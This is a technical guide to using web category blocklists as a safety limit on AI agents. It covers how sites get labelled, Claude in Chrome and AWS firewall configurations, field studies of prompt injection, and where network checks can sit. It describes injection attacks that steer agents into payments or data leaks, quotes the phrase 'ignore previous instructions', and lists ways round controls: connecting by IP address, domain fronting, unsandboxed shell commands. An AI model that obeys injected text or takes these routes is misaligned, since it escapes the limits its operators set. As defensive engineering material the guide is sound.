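# Web category blocklists as a safety limit on AI agents: how to set one, test one and judge what it can be relied on for

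## What a category blocklist is and how agents come under one

A category blocklist is a rule that blocks every website labelled with a forbidden category, such as adult content, gambling or piracy, and allows the rest. Whoever sets the rule chooses the categories, and a categorization service decides which sites belong to them. The service is a company or project that labels websites by category and sells or publishes the labels. Schools, libraries and offices have used category blocklists to restrict people's browsing since the 1990s, and companies now apply them to AI agents too. An agent here is an AI model that opens pages, clicks, types and runs tools to carry out a task, with little or no human review of each step.

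The main appeal of a category blocklist is that one line of configuration can cover thousands of sites that no administrator could name one by one. However, the rule depends on a label that somebody attached earlier, usually to the whole site, and never on what the agent does there.

### Where the labels come from

Most labels start with a crawler, a program that visits sites automatically and copies some of their pages. A classifier, a statistical model trained on pages that people have already sorted, then assigns one or more categories based on the text and sometimes the images and links. Human reviewers check far fewer sites, usually those that are popular, those for which the classifier gave an uncertain answer, and those whose owners or visitors have complained about a label. Services also use outside feeds, such as those from security companies that track phishing.

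Labelling normally happens before the agent requests the site, so a label records a judgement about what a crawler or reviewer saw on an earlier day. The label may have been wrong from the start or become outdated, or the site may have no label.

Coverage is the share of sites for which a service gives any meaningful label. Catch rate (recall, in statistics) is the share of truly forbidden sites that the block refuses. Suppose an operator lists 1,000 piracy sites, and the service labels 900 of them but files only 700 under piracy. Coverage is 90%, but the catch rate is 70%, because 200 sites are filed under permitted categories such as entertainment and 100 have no label. A buyer therefore can't infer the catch rate from the coverage a supplier advertises. Overblocking is the opposite of missing a forbidden site. It means refusing sites that do not belong to a forbidden category or that the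 task legitimately needs.

Buyers often learn little about how a service labels sites. *URL and Domain Category Filtering*, the developer guide to a firewall sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists 51 categories and describes the database behind them as automatically maintained, without explaining the method. Categories also differ between suppliers. The AWS list has categories for adult content, gambling and financial services but none for piracy, so an operator who wants to keep an agent away from pirated films would have to use a related one, such as "Criminal and Illegal Activities", or add the sites by hand.

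### One lookup, step by step

Suppose an agent has the task of finding out where a certain film is on sale, and a search result points it to https://films.example.net/new/4471.

1. The agent proposes the address. A model cannot open a page by itself. It writes a request to a tool ("navigate to this address"), and ordinary software around the model carries the request out. The check sits in that software or further along the network, and it does not need the model's cooperation.
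2. The software extracts the hostname, the site name without the path that follows it: here films.example.net. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this step for its programming agent Claude Code in Anthropic's *Data usage*. Before fetching a page, the tool sends the hostname to an Anthropic server, and sends neither the path nor any page contents. Every page at that hostname therefore gets the same answer.
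3. The software finds the label. It looks first in a cache, a short-term store of recent answers, and queries the service only if the cache holds nothing. Claude Code keeps each answer for five minutes.
4. A rule turns the label into an outcome: allow, ask a person, or refuse.
5. The software opens the page, shows a permission prompt, or returns an error to the agent.

The third step can take more than one lookup. When the AWS firewall has the full address, it makes up to 30 successive lookups to match the path, then tries the domain if it finds nothing. When it has only the hostname, it makes up to ten lookups through the levels of the name. AWS does not state the order, but presumably the firewall tries the most specific name first and then its parents. If so, a blog on a hosting company's domain, with no entry of its own, gets the company's label.

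A site can carry several labels, and a filter will block it if any one of them is forbidden. When AWS tested a gambling rule on the betting site draftkings.com for a walkthrough aimed at schools, the log listed three labels for the site: Gambling, Hobbies and Interest, and Sports and Recreation. The firewall cut the connection even though the rule named only gambling.

An uncategorized site has no label from the service, so a default rule determines whether it is blocked. Newly registered domains are the obvious example, because crawlers and reviewers have had little time to look at them. Depending on the service, "newly registered" usually means registered within the last 24 hours to 30 days.

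Claude Code does not fetch a page if the blocklist lookup fails, for example because the local network blocks Anthropic's server. An administrator can fix this by allowing access to the server, or by turning the check off with a single setting, after which the tool will try any address. Anthropic advises anyone who turns the check off but still needs to restrict domains to add permission rules. Anyone who relies on the check should know who can change that setting.

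An outsider can see the reply but not the reasons for it. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent look at the same tool, includes a sample reply that consists of a domain name and a field, "can_fetch", set to true. The author called the exact rules opaque, but guessed that the list covers obviously malicious domains and may also account for copyright traps. This leaves it unclear whether Claude Code's list works by category.

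### Allowlists and lists of malicious sites

A list of known malicious sites names domains that security researchers have tied to attacks, such as pages that imitate a bank's login or servers that control infected computers. A category label describes a site without implying wrongdoing, so a lawful casino still belongs under gambling. Products mix the two. The AWS categories, for example, include Malware, Phishing and "Command and Control" in the same list as Pets and Travel.

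An allowlist permits only the sites named on it, so it refuses a site that nobody has examined. A list of malicious sites lets such a site through, and so does a category blocklist unless the operator has set the default rule to refuse.

One policy can hold several of these rules, and their order matters. In the school walkthrough, AWS permits one shop by name, permits the whole News category, rejects Gambling, and drops everything else by default. The gambling rule changes almost nothing, since the default already drops any site that the first two rules don't permit. The firewall applies rules in the order the administrator wrote them, so a site labeled both News and Gambling would pass under the News rule before the gambling rule was applied.

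### From school networks to agents

Schools traditionally filtered the web with an on-site appliance, according to the same walkthrough. In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 made filtering a condition of certain federal funds for schools and libraries. Employers filtered mostly to limit wasted time and liability.

The designers of these systems had a person at a browser in mind. Most pupils who meet a refusal page read it and then do something else, but an agent still has a task to finish. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that, in one of the browser agent's modes, when a safety check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to complete the task or stops to ask the user. That is sensible behaviour, but it means that a refusal often leads to another attempt elsewhere, and the next site in the search results may be one that the service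 missed, like the 300 in the invented example.

A filter for people mainly guards against what they might see. An agent also faces prompt injection, text placed in a page, email or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. This text can appear on any site where strangers can post, and it is hard to tell from a site's category whether they can.

An agent can come under a category blocklist in two ways. The company that makes the agent may build the check into the product, and every user then gets the categories the company chose. Or the operator may run the agent inside a network whose firewall filters all outgoing traffic. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide to controlling what leaves a cloud network, describes the second arrangement, in which an agent's traffic takes the same path through the firewall as any other program's and is checked against the same domain lists.

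Because web traffic is encrypted, a firewall can read less of it than software inside the browser can. It usually relies on Server Name Indication (SNI), the hostname that a client sends, normally unencrypted, when it opens an encrypted connection. To check the full address and the content, the operator needs TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic at a proxy. The SNI can also be misleading. In domain fronting, a client sends one hostname in the SNI, then requests a different one from a shared server inside the encrypted connection.

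### The block in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in the user's own browser. According to the *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, Anthropic released it to 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025, to 10,000 in mid-September, and to all paying customers on 18 December. Anthropic said in its launch post, *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), that it had blocked Claude from certain high-risk categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content.

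Anthropic has since loosened the rule for financial sites. According to *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks the user's permission for these sites, but it still cannot open adult sites or known pirated-content sites. Anthropic says it has probably not captured every site in these categories and invites users to report omissions. The date of the change is uncertain, as the release notes up to December 2025 do not mention it. Separate rules on conduct still apply on every site, and they prohibit Claude from making purchases, financial transactions or trades even with the user's permission.

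A look at the mechanism comes from a developer who read the extension's code. sshh12 (2026), in *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, reports that the extension sends each domain to an Anthropic server and receives one of four levels, which it then caches for five minutes:

| Level | What the extension does, as sshh12 reports it |
|---|---|
| category0 | Applies no restriction |
| category1 and category2 | Blocks the site and shows a refusal page in its place |
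| category3 | Asks every time, and does not offer "always allow" |

A further value marks sites that the user's own organization has blocked. This account is one outsider's reading of one version, published on 1 March 2026, and the extension may have changed since. It also covers only the code on the user's machine, which handles the server's answer once it arrives. Anthropic's server decides which sites belong at which level. sshh12 does not establish that financial sites sit at category3 and the other two groups at the blocked levels, though that would be a natural guess.

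The "ask" outcome only works if somebody is there to answer. An agent running overnight will wait, unless its operator has set the software to approve everything. In Anthropic's "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude does not pause to ask and no automatic check reviews its actions. It is unclear from the guide whether the prompt for financial sites still appears in that mode, so an administrator who relies on the prompt ought to test this.

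It is hard to tell from what Anthropic has published how much safety the block itself contributes. At launch the company ran 123 test cases of prompt injection, covering 29 attack scenarios, in the extension's autonomous mode. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them. The safeguards Anthropic describes alongside those figures include the category block, revised instructions to the model and early versions of classifiers that look for suspicious text, and there is no separate figure for the block. In the one successful attack described in the post, an email contained instructions for Claude to delete the user's messages. Email was not among the categories Anthropic named as blocked, so the block probably played no part in that case. The company now gives a success rate below 0.08% for its current configuration, but that figure comes from a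 different test and also covers all the safeguards together.

### Category filtering in AWS Network Firewall

AWS Network Firewall filters traffic between a customer's cloud network and the internet. It launched in November 2020, and for its first five years customers could control web access only with lists of domains and hand-written rules. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Network Firewall* dates the category keywords to 16 January 2026, and AWS (2026) announced them on 27 January. The announcement focused on employees' use of generative AI services, social media and streaming sites, rather than on limiting what agents can do.

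With AWS's filtering, unlike Claude in Chrome, the operator chooses everything. *Simplifying policy management with URL and Domain Category filtering* describes a policy that allows OpenAI's sites and blocks all others in the category "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The exception has to come first, for the reason already given. A test connection to the chatbot site chat.mistral.ai failed as intended, and the log shows that the service had also filed the site under Social Networking. An operator who wanted to block social networks but allow chatbots would therefore have blocked this site too.

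The first rule in the same walkthrough only writes an alert to the log, so an administrator who copies it and stops there will block nothing. But a single category rule like this is enough to make the firewall record the categories of every connection it checks, permitted or not. An operator can therefore let an agent run under an alert rule for a while and see which categories its ordinary work touches before blocking any.

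The document history lists no further change to the categories up to April 2026. In May, AWS's *Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall Adds Threat and Content Domain Categories* (2026) announced categories for another product, the company's DNS filter, which acts earlier, when a program looks up a hostname's numerical address. Customers can now block adult and gambling domains, along with threat types such as spam and phishing. The older lists of malicious domains remain available as a separate, more basic tier.

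### Exposure or limit

The companies that supply these blocks tend to recommend a stricter control for agents, an allowlist. Anthropic advises organizations to begin with a restrictive allowlist and widen it as they gain confidence. Any blocklist an organization adds applies on top of the default categories. Where an organization has enabled the settings for American health-privacy law, the extension is off by default, and after an owner turns it on, it still cannot open any site until the owner permits specific sites or changes the default policy. AWS recommends permitting the specific endpoints an agent needs instead of opening broad categories, and in a post on AgentCore, its platform for running agents, it describes a domain allowlist as the first of several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how to set up an allowlist for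 OpenAI's agents by setting the default to Block and then adding the approved sites. If two of OpenAI's rules conflict, Block applies regardless of their order.

A category blocklist is still useful. It keeps an agent from blundering into the forbidden sites it catches, and for an agent on routine errands that may be most of what the operator wanted. A risk limit has to meet a harder standard, because it is trusted to bound the harm even when the agent errs or has been manipulated. An attacker who controls the agent's next step needs only one site that the labels have missed, and Anthropic concedes that such sites probably exist. Can an operator still count a category blocklist as a risk limit, or only as a way to reduce ordinary exposure?

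## Decide which harms the block is meant to prevent

An operator should write down the harms the block is meant to prevent before choosing any categories. A category blocklist can come close to a real limit on losses that can happen only on one kind of site, but it does very little to prevent losses that can happen anywhere.

Each entry in the list of harms should name a loss and the event that causes it. "Finance" is a poor entry because it names a kind of site rather than a loss. "The agent spends more than £50 without approval" is better because it covers spending through a bank and through a shop that has the company's card on file. The operator then asks whether blocking the category would make the loss impossible, and whether the same loss could occur on a site that the task needs. If it could, something other than the category block has to prevent it.

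*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes agents along seven dimensions. Three of them help sort the harms: how much the agent relies on untrusted outside material, how sensitive the data it can access is, and what it can do besides write text. A site's category label contains none of this information. For example, an agent that has the user's logins and can press "send" has the same powers on a recipe site as on a bank's.

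| Harm | Where it lies | Tied to a kind of site? | What category denial can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to illegal or explicit material | The destination | Mostly | Prevent visits to every site the labels catch |
| Unwanted payments or trades | The action taken | Trades mostly, payments hardly | Close off banks and brokers, but not a shop's checkout |
| Prompt injection | The content of one page | No | Remove only those pages that happen to fall in a blocked category |
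| Leaking private data | The data sent | Partly for where the data is kept, no for where it can go | Keep the agent away from some sites that hold private data |
| Malware | The content of one page or file, or the destination if attackers built the site | Partly | Little by subject matter; a list of malicious sites fits better |
| Posting or messaging in the user's name | The action taken | Partly | Close off social networks altogether, reading included |

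Injected text does no harm until the agent acts on it, and the resulting harm falls under one of the other rows. Prompt injection still needs its own row because operators often set a block with it in mind. An agent can also lose money without any injected instruction. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who plant false data, such as a wrong value in a financial transaction, which the agent then treats as correct.

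The suppliers themselves add controls on actions such as payments and messages. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes that the agent in Google's Chrome browser tries to pause before any purchase, payment or message, whatever the site. Separately, it asks the user before it opens certain banking or medical sites, which it checks against a fixed list. At launch, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome likewise asked the user before purchases and other high-risk actions, and Anthropic also prohibits it from trading stocks or making investment transactions. The site's name is not enough to judge an action by, as Villa and Tan (2026) explain in *Prismata*, because the same kind of click on one shopping page might complete an order, reply to a stranger's review or open an advertisement.

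A block can keep an agent away from some private data without stopping it from leaking data it can still reach. Anthropic gives the example of a to-do list containing invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the same document. Blocking financial sites would defeat this attack because the agent couldn't reach the statements. It would not protect private data already in the document or in the user's inbox, and most offices have to permit the document editor through which the data leaks.

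### The case for blocking by category

The best argument for a category blocklist is that it does not depend on the model's judgement. Google (2026), in guidance for developers of browser agents, separates deterministic guardrails, which work the same way every time, from probabilistic ones, which rely on a model's reading of the text. Because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream, Google concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. Its examples of deterministic guardrails include restricting the sites an agent can interact with and asking the user to confirm actions. The guidance does not mention category blocks, but the same reasoning applies to them. A check outside the model blocks the same sites even when a malicious page has completely fooled the agent.

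The block also adds little delay and doesn't require anyone to watch the agent. An administrator can check the rule directly by testing a handful of addresses and reading the refusals in a log, which isn't possible with a model's disposition to behave well.

A category blocklist is most useful against accidental visits. Suppose the agent that was looking for a film on sale finds pirate sites among its search results. If the block catches 70% of pirate sites, as in the earlier example, and every pirate site is equally likely to turn up, it prevents about 70% of these visits. This estimate holds only if nobody is steering the agent towards the sites that the labels miss, as an attacker would.

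A block can even interrupt an attack that begins on a permitted page. If a comment under a news story tells the agent to open an account with an online casino, and the agent follows the injected instruction, the block still stops it from reaching the casino's site. A blocklist is a good control, and one of the least expensive, for an operator whose main worry is that an agent on company equipment will open pornography or place bets on a known gambling site.

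The rule is deterministic, but the label it relies on usually comes from a statistical classifier. If the label is wrong, the rule repeats the same error every time until somebody corrects it, so an attacker who finds one missed site can keep using it.

### Where injected instructions turn up

The case for a category blocklist is much weaker for prompt injection. Parker lists malicious sites as one carrier, along with user reviews and third-party content in embedded frames, and Google gives priority to social media posts and advertisements in its tests of Chrome's agent. Shops, newspapers and forums are full of such material. Villa and Tan sampled over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from more than 1,500 of the most visited sites. That figure counts places where an attacker could put text, not actual attacks. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents and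 found that content posted on public websites could make an agent leak data or post as the user.

The largest count of real injections comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026). They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched these pages for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and articles that only quote such phrases. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-facing machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

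That is roughly one page in 124,000, but agents don't open pages at random, so they may meet these pages more often than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two live campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, whose operators pushed their pages up the search results. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. A correct label might put the second site under finance, but the first looks like the documentation that a programming agent routinely reads.

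Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had placed the text in the Common Crawl pages:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third parties whose material the site hosts, such as job advertisers | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, in comments and forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Site operators placed four-fifths of the injections, and much of the text across the whole collection seems meant to keep AI crawlers away or spoil their output. Visitors placed under 2%, but on 81 of the 285 hosts, and the owners of those sites may have done no more than leave comments open. The count by host is more useful for setting a block because a category blocklist allows or blocks whole sites.

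The researchers assigned a topic to each domain, much as a categorization service would, to see which kinds of site were affected. Job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone service providers had raised rates of injection, even among some of the more popular sites. Banking and air travel had comparatively low rates, which the researchers think probably reflects tighter controls. An operator who blocked financial sites as a defence against injection would be blocking sites with relatively little of it and leaving job boards and shops open. The good reasons to keep an agent away from a bank concern what the agent could do there.

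Better or fresher labels would not close this gap. The researchers found copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained an injection then, so the labelling services had plenty of time to visit them. But a category label records what a site is about, so "job board" is still the correct label for a job board with an injection in one of its advertisements. A human reviewer would probably not notice the injected text, because about 87% of the injections were invisible on the page.

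These counts are a lower bound. The search covered known phrases, excluded email and private messages, mostly missed pages behind a login, and would not have caught a site that shows its injection only to AI agents. Most of the injections it found were weak, though. Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract secrets, and 157 tried to trigger commands such as deleting a database. The researchers also gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models, in four formats, and asked for a summary. Small models followed the injected text in 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and the two closed-source models followed it in 0.6% of all their runs. This was a mild test, since the models had no tools and nothing of value was at risk.

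Google also scanned Common Crawl for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, notices telling AI agents to stay away, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Common Crawl omits most social media, which Google has left for a separate study.

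Security companies have published smaller collections with more detail about individual sites. Unit 42, the research team of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases in 2026. One was a site impersonating a well-known betting brand, which a gambling block would catch if the label were right. The others included a blog selling running shoes, a site offering 3D models, a spa in Costa Rica and several personal pages. Operators are unlikely to block any category that covers these other sites.

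Four of the 12 cases were attempts to make the agent spend money, at least two of them through Stripe or PayPal. Blocking financial services might stop the payment, depending on whether the categorization service puts payment processors in that category. An agent whose job includes buying things will need those processors, so its operator would probably have to exempt them.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, lists ten more live sites and describes none of them as adult, gambling or piracy sites. The two collections overlap, since both include a page with instructions for the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Both companies sell protection against these attacks and chose their own examples, so the lists show that injections occur on ordinary sites, but not how often. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect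 prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Adult and piracy sites may still carry more than their share of injections. Khodayari and colleagues do not single them out as better or worse than other sites, and the other collections give no rates by kind of site. Even if they do carry more, blocking them would leave an agent exposed to injections on job boards, shops and comment sections. Anthropic advises users to avoid unfamiliar websites and those with user-generated content from unknown sources. This is sensible advice, but no single blocklist category covers both a shop with reviews and a newspaper with comments.

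### Why Anthropic's test results say little about the block

Anthropic's launch test of Claude in Chrome doesn't show whether the blocklist prevents prompt injection. The attack success rate over the 123 test cases fell from 23.6% to 11.2% when several safeguards were added together, so the blocklist might account for most of the drop or none of it.

There is reason to suspect that the block's share of the credit was small. The block can affect a test case only if the attack needs the agent to open a site in a blocked category, and the one successful attack that Anthropic described needed only the user's inbox. Anthropic separately tested four browser-specific attack types, including hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title, and the new safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to zero. A tab title can carry instructions on any site, so the other safeguards probably account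 for most of that drop.

Even the 23.6% baseline is unclear. The launch post's text describes it as the rate without safety mitigations, but the chart caption says the browser product already had the "previous safety mitigations". Also, 11.2% of 123 cases is 13.8, which isn't a whole number, so Anthropic presumably ran at least some cases more than once. Without the number of runs, an outsider can't work out the margin of error.

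Later figures also don't measure the blocklist separately. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model was new and Anthropic had also added safeguards since the pilot. The current figure of less than 0.08% comes from an internal test that combines attack techniques already known to work.

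Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports one result that separates the effects of some of the safeguards. On an evaluation the company first developed for the pilot, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the classifiers and similar detectors removed. Most of the improvement on that test therefore probably comes from the models, which have become better at ignoring injected text. It is not clear from the announcement whether the site block was active during those runs.

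The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded, in this case across 129 browser scenarios described in Anthropic's own documentation for the model. A test in which every attack already fails cannot measure a blocklist's effect, because there is nothing left for the block to prevent. Harder tests still leave some room to measure that effect. In a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

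### A test that would isolate the block

To measure the block's share, a tester would run the same attacks against the same model in four configurations. The figures here are invented:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 24% |
| Category block only | 22% |
| All other safeguards, no category block | 12% |
| All safeguards, including the category block | 11% |

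On its own, the block is worth two percentage points. Added to the other safeguards, it is worth one, because they already stop some of the attacks it would stop. An operator who has the other safeguards should use the smaller figure.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the design of the test. Some attacks must succeed when the block is off, or the test can't show that the block prevented anything. The pages must be on hostnames that the categorization service has had the chance to label, since a mock bank on a private test server can't be used to check how the service labels real sites. The mix of sites should also resemble the places where injections occur, because putting every attack on a gambling site, for example, would make the block seem more effective than it is.

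The tester should record each request the block refuses, to distinguish an attack that the block stopped from one that the model ignored. After a refusal, the agent may still carry out the attacker's instructions on another site, so the tester should count the loss at the end of the task, separately for each row of the table of harms.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. A tester would need about 2,900 independent runs in each of the two configurations to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 11.2% to 9% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same cases in both would reduce that number, but 123 cases run once would still be too few.

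Before running the larger experiment, the tester should go through the attacks that succeeded with the block off and count how many required the agent to open a site in a forbidden category. The block could not have stopped more attacks than that, even if every site were labelled correctly. If the count is zero, the larger experiment is unnecessary for those attacks.

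## Choose where the check sits and which traffic passes through it

A check can block only the requests that pass through it, and can judge only the parts of them that it can read. Operators usually choose among five places: the DNS resolver, which turns a hostname into a numerical address; a firewall that reads the SNI; a proxy with TLS inspection; the browser or a browser extension; and the agent's own fetch tool, which retrieves pages without a browser.

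Suppose share.example.com is a file-sharing site full of ordinary documents, but one user has filled the folder share.example.com/u/freefilms with pirated films. The categorization service categorizes the site as technology. The operator has forbidden piracy, and the agent requests a page in that folder.

| Where the check sits | What it can read | What happens to the page |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | The hostname, when a program looks it up | Passes |
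| Firewall reading SNI | The hostname, when the connection opens | Passes |
| Proxy with TLS inspection | The full address and the page content | Blocked if the folder has its own label or a content rule matches |
| Browser or extension | The full address and the page content | Blocked if the rule uses the path, otherwise passes |
| Agent's fetch tool | The full address and the text that comes back | Blocked if the rule uses the path, otherwise passes |

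A resolver or an SNI firewall could stop this page only by blocking all of share.example.com, including the documents that the agent may need.

### Checks that read only the hostname

The DNS resolver is the easiest place to put the check because it requires no certificates and no software on the agent's machine. When the resolver refuses a lookup, the program doesn't get the address it needs to connect. But the check has no effect on a program that already has the IP address or uses a different resolver, so the operator has to block other resolvers and keep them blocked.

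An SNI firewall checks the connection itself. According to AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), an agent could get around it by looking up a blocked domain and then connecting by numerical address, so AWS recommends pairing the firewall with a DNS filter. The DNS filter also helps against programs that smuggle data out inside DNS lookups, which an SNI firewall would not detect. Another weakness of SNI firewalls is that browsers increasingly encrypt the SNI, as AWS warns in its school walkthrough.

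Both checks preserve privacy fairly well. In *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna recorded the programming agent's encrypted traffic and found that an observer can read hostnames but not full addresses, headers or page contents. So the operator gets a log of the sites the agent visited, but not of what it read there.

A hostname block can look like a network fault to the agent. In AWS's test, the firewall reset the connection. In the walkthrough for *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a tool from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, a request to a blocked site times out. An agent that gets no explanation may waste time retrying. A check closer to the agent can report the reason. For example, when Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the command's result includes the refused hostname.

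### What decryption adds

AWS Network Firewall has separate keywords for matching a domain's category and matching a full address's category. According to AWS, the domain keyword uses only the hostname and needs no decryption. The address keyword uses the whole address, but for encrypted traffic it works only if the operator has turned on TLS inspection. There are three possible outcomes for the pirate folder:

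- With a domain rule, the firewall reads share.example.com, finds the technology label and lets the request through.
- With an address rule but no TLS inspection, the firewall can't evaluate the encrypted request, so the rule never applies. The request passes, even though the policy appears to cover it.
- With an address rule and TLS inspection, the firewall looks for a label on the path. If the folder has a piracy label, the firewall blocks the request. If the path has no label, the firewall falls back to the label for the domain, and the request passes.

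Decryption therefore helps category matching only where the service has labelled individual paths. AWS's guide doesn't give the number of paths in its database. An operator could get a rough idea of the coverage by collecting a few dozen forbidden pages on general-purpose sites and comparing their logged categories with and without decryption. If the categories hardly change, decryption isn't worth using for this purpose.

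TLS inspection also lets the firewall match decrypted content against rules, according to an AWS post on the feature. The category keywords don't use that content, so the operator would have to write content rules or connect a classifier to catch a pirate page by its text.

The same problem affects rules that permit sites. *CVE-2026-54316*, an entry by the security company Miggo, describes a flaw in Claude Code, whose fetch tool had pre-approved huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. The approval named only the hostname, so it covered every path, including attacker-controlled repositories. An attacker who got injected text in front of the agent could leak data through requests to those repositories without the user seeing a permission prompt.

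### What TLS inspection costs

An inspecting proxy decrypts everything sent through it unless the operator exempts a site. The decrypted traffic can include passwords, the contents of the user's inbox and the agent's exchanges with the company that hosts the model. The proxy and its logs then hold some of the private data that the operator wanted to protect, so both need to be secured.

Inspection can also break connections, because the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the site's, and a program that does not trust the proxy's root certificate will refuse to connect. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* says that Claude Code trusts the operating system's certificate store by default, so inspection products from companies such as Zscaler work once their root certificate is in that store. Other programs the agent runs may behave differently. Anthropic's sandbox guide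 warns that gh, gcloud and terraform, three common developer tools, may fail certificate checks inside the sandbox on a Mac. It suggests two fixes, both of which loosen the sandbox: running the tools outside it with the user's full access or, for operators with an inspecting proxy, using a setting called "enableWeakerNetworkIsolation".

Hosted agents need the certificate too. AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) describes a similar failure with internal company sites that use a private certificate authority, where every encrypted connection ends in a validation error. AWS added support for custom root certificates to AgentCore's browser and code interpreter in March 2026, but someone still has to replace those certificates before they expire.

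Connecting a company proxy can also turn off Claude Code's own domain rules, depending on how it is connected. Claude Code's sandbox has a built-in proxy that checks hostnames without decrypting traffic, so it can't rule out domain fronting. Anthropic advises operators who need stronger protection to replace it with their own proxy that inspects traffic. Claude Code's lists of allowed and denied domains and its approval prompts then no longer apply to traffic sent to the new proxy, which has to enforce the whole policy. If the operator instead keeps the built-in proxy and has it forward traffic to the company's proxy, Claude Code's lists still apply.

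### Checks in the browser and the fetch tool

A check inside the browser avoids the certificate problem because the browser already has the full address and the decrypted page. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026), customers can use Chrome's enterprise policies to restrict an agent to specific addresses. According to AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies*, a "managed" policy applies to every session of that browser, and nobody can override it. A "recommended" policy has lower priority, and the operator must apply it again for each session.

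A check can have access to the full address and still not use it. Claude in Chrome, in the version that sshh12 examined, sends Anthropic only the site's name, so the pirate folder would be classified the same way as the rest of share.example.com. Claude Code's fetch tool also sends only the site's name.

Sending only the hostname is better for privacy than sending the full address, but it still tells Anthropic which sites the agent visits. Anthropic runs this check whichever company hosts the model, so a business that uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud still sends the hostnames to Anthropic. The general setting that turns off non-essential traffic doesn't stop the check.

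Anthropic also offers developers a fetch tool through its API. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says the tool's domain filter accepts paths such as example.com/blog. A developer could block share.example.com/u/freefilms and leave the rest of the site open, but would have to know about the folder and add it by hand.

A check built into the browser or fetch tool needs little network maintenance. Its main weakness is that it covers only that tool, and most agents have several.

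### List the routes to the web

The operator should list every way the agent can obtain something from the web, then work out which check covers each one. Claude Code is a useful example because its documentation is unusually detailed. It can run shell commands, fetch pages, search, and use MCP servers, which are programs that connect it to other tools and services. Its sandbox limits which domains shell commands and the processes they start can reach. The sandbox is off by default and does not cover the fetch tool, local MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points.

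The first two columns of answers below follow Anthropic's documentation. The last column is an inference from where each request starts, and it assumes that all traffic from the user's machine goes through the firewall.

| Route in Claude Code | Anthropic's blocklist check | The sandbox's domain rules | A firewall on the operator's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool (WebFetch) | Yes | No | Yes |
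| Shell command in the sandbox | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shell command outside the sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Live data feed (a WebSocket opened by the Monitor tool) | No | Partly | Yes |
| Local MCP servers and hooks | No | No | Only requests that start on the user's machine |
| Search tool (WebSearch) | No | No | Only the connection to Anthropic |

No column covers every route. An operator who relied on Anthropic's blocklist would filter only one of the six. Blocking a site in the fetch tool's permission rules does little if the agent has an unsandboxed shell, because Claude can still reach any address with download commands such as curl, according to Anthropic's tools reference. The settings also affect each other. For example, if the user permits a domain for the fetch tool, sandboxed shell commands can normally reach it too.

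Exceptions move commands from one row to another. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the permission mode, a person approves the retry, a classifier model reviews it, or it runs without a prompt. A standing rule that permits the command also permits the retry. Administrators can turn retries off, and should also review the list of commands excluded from the sandbox, since any command on it can connect to any host.

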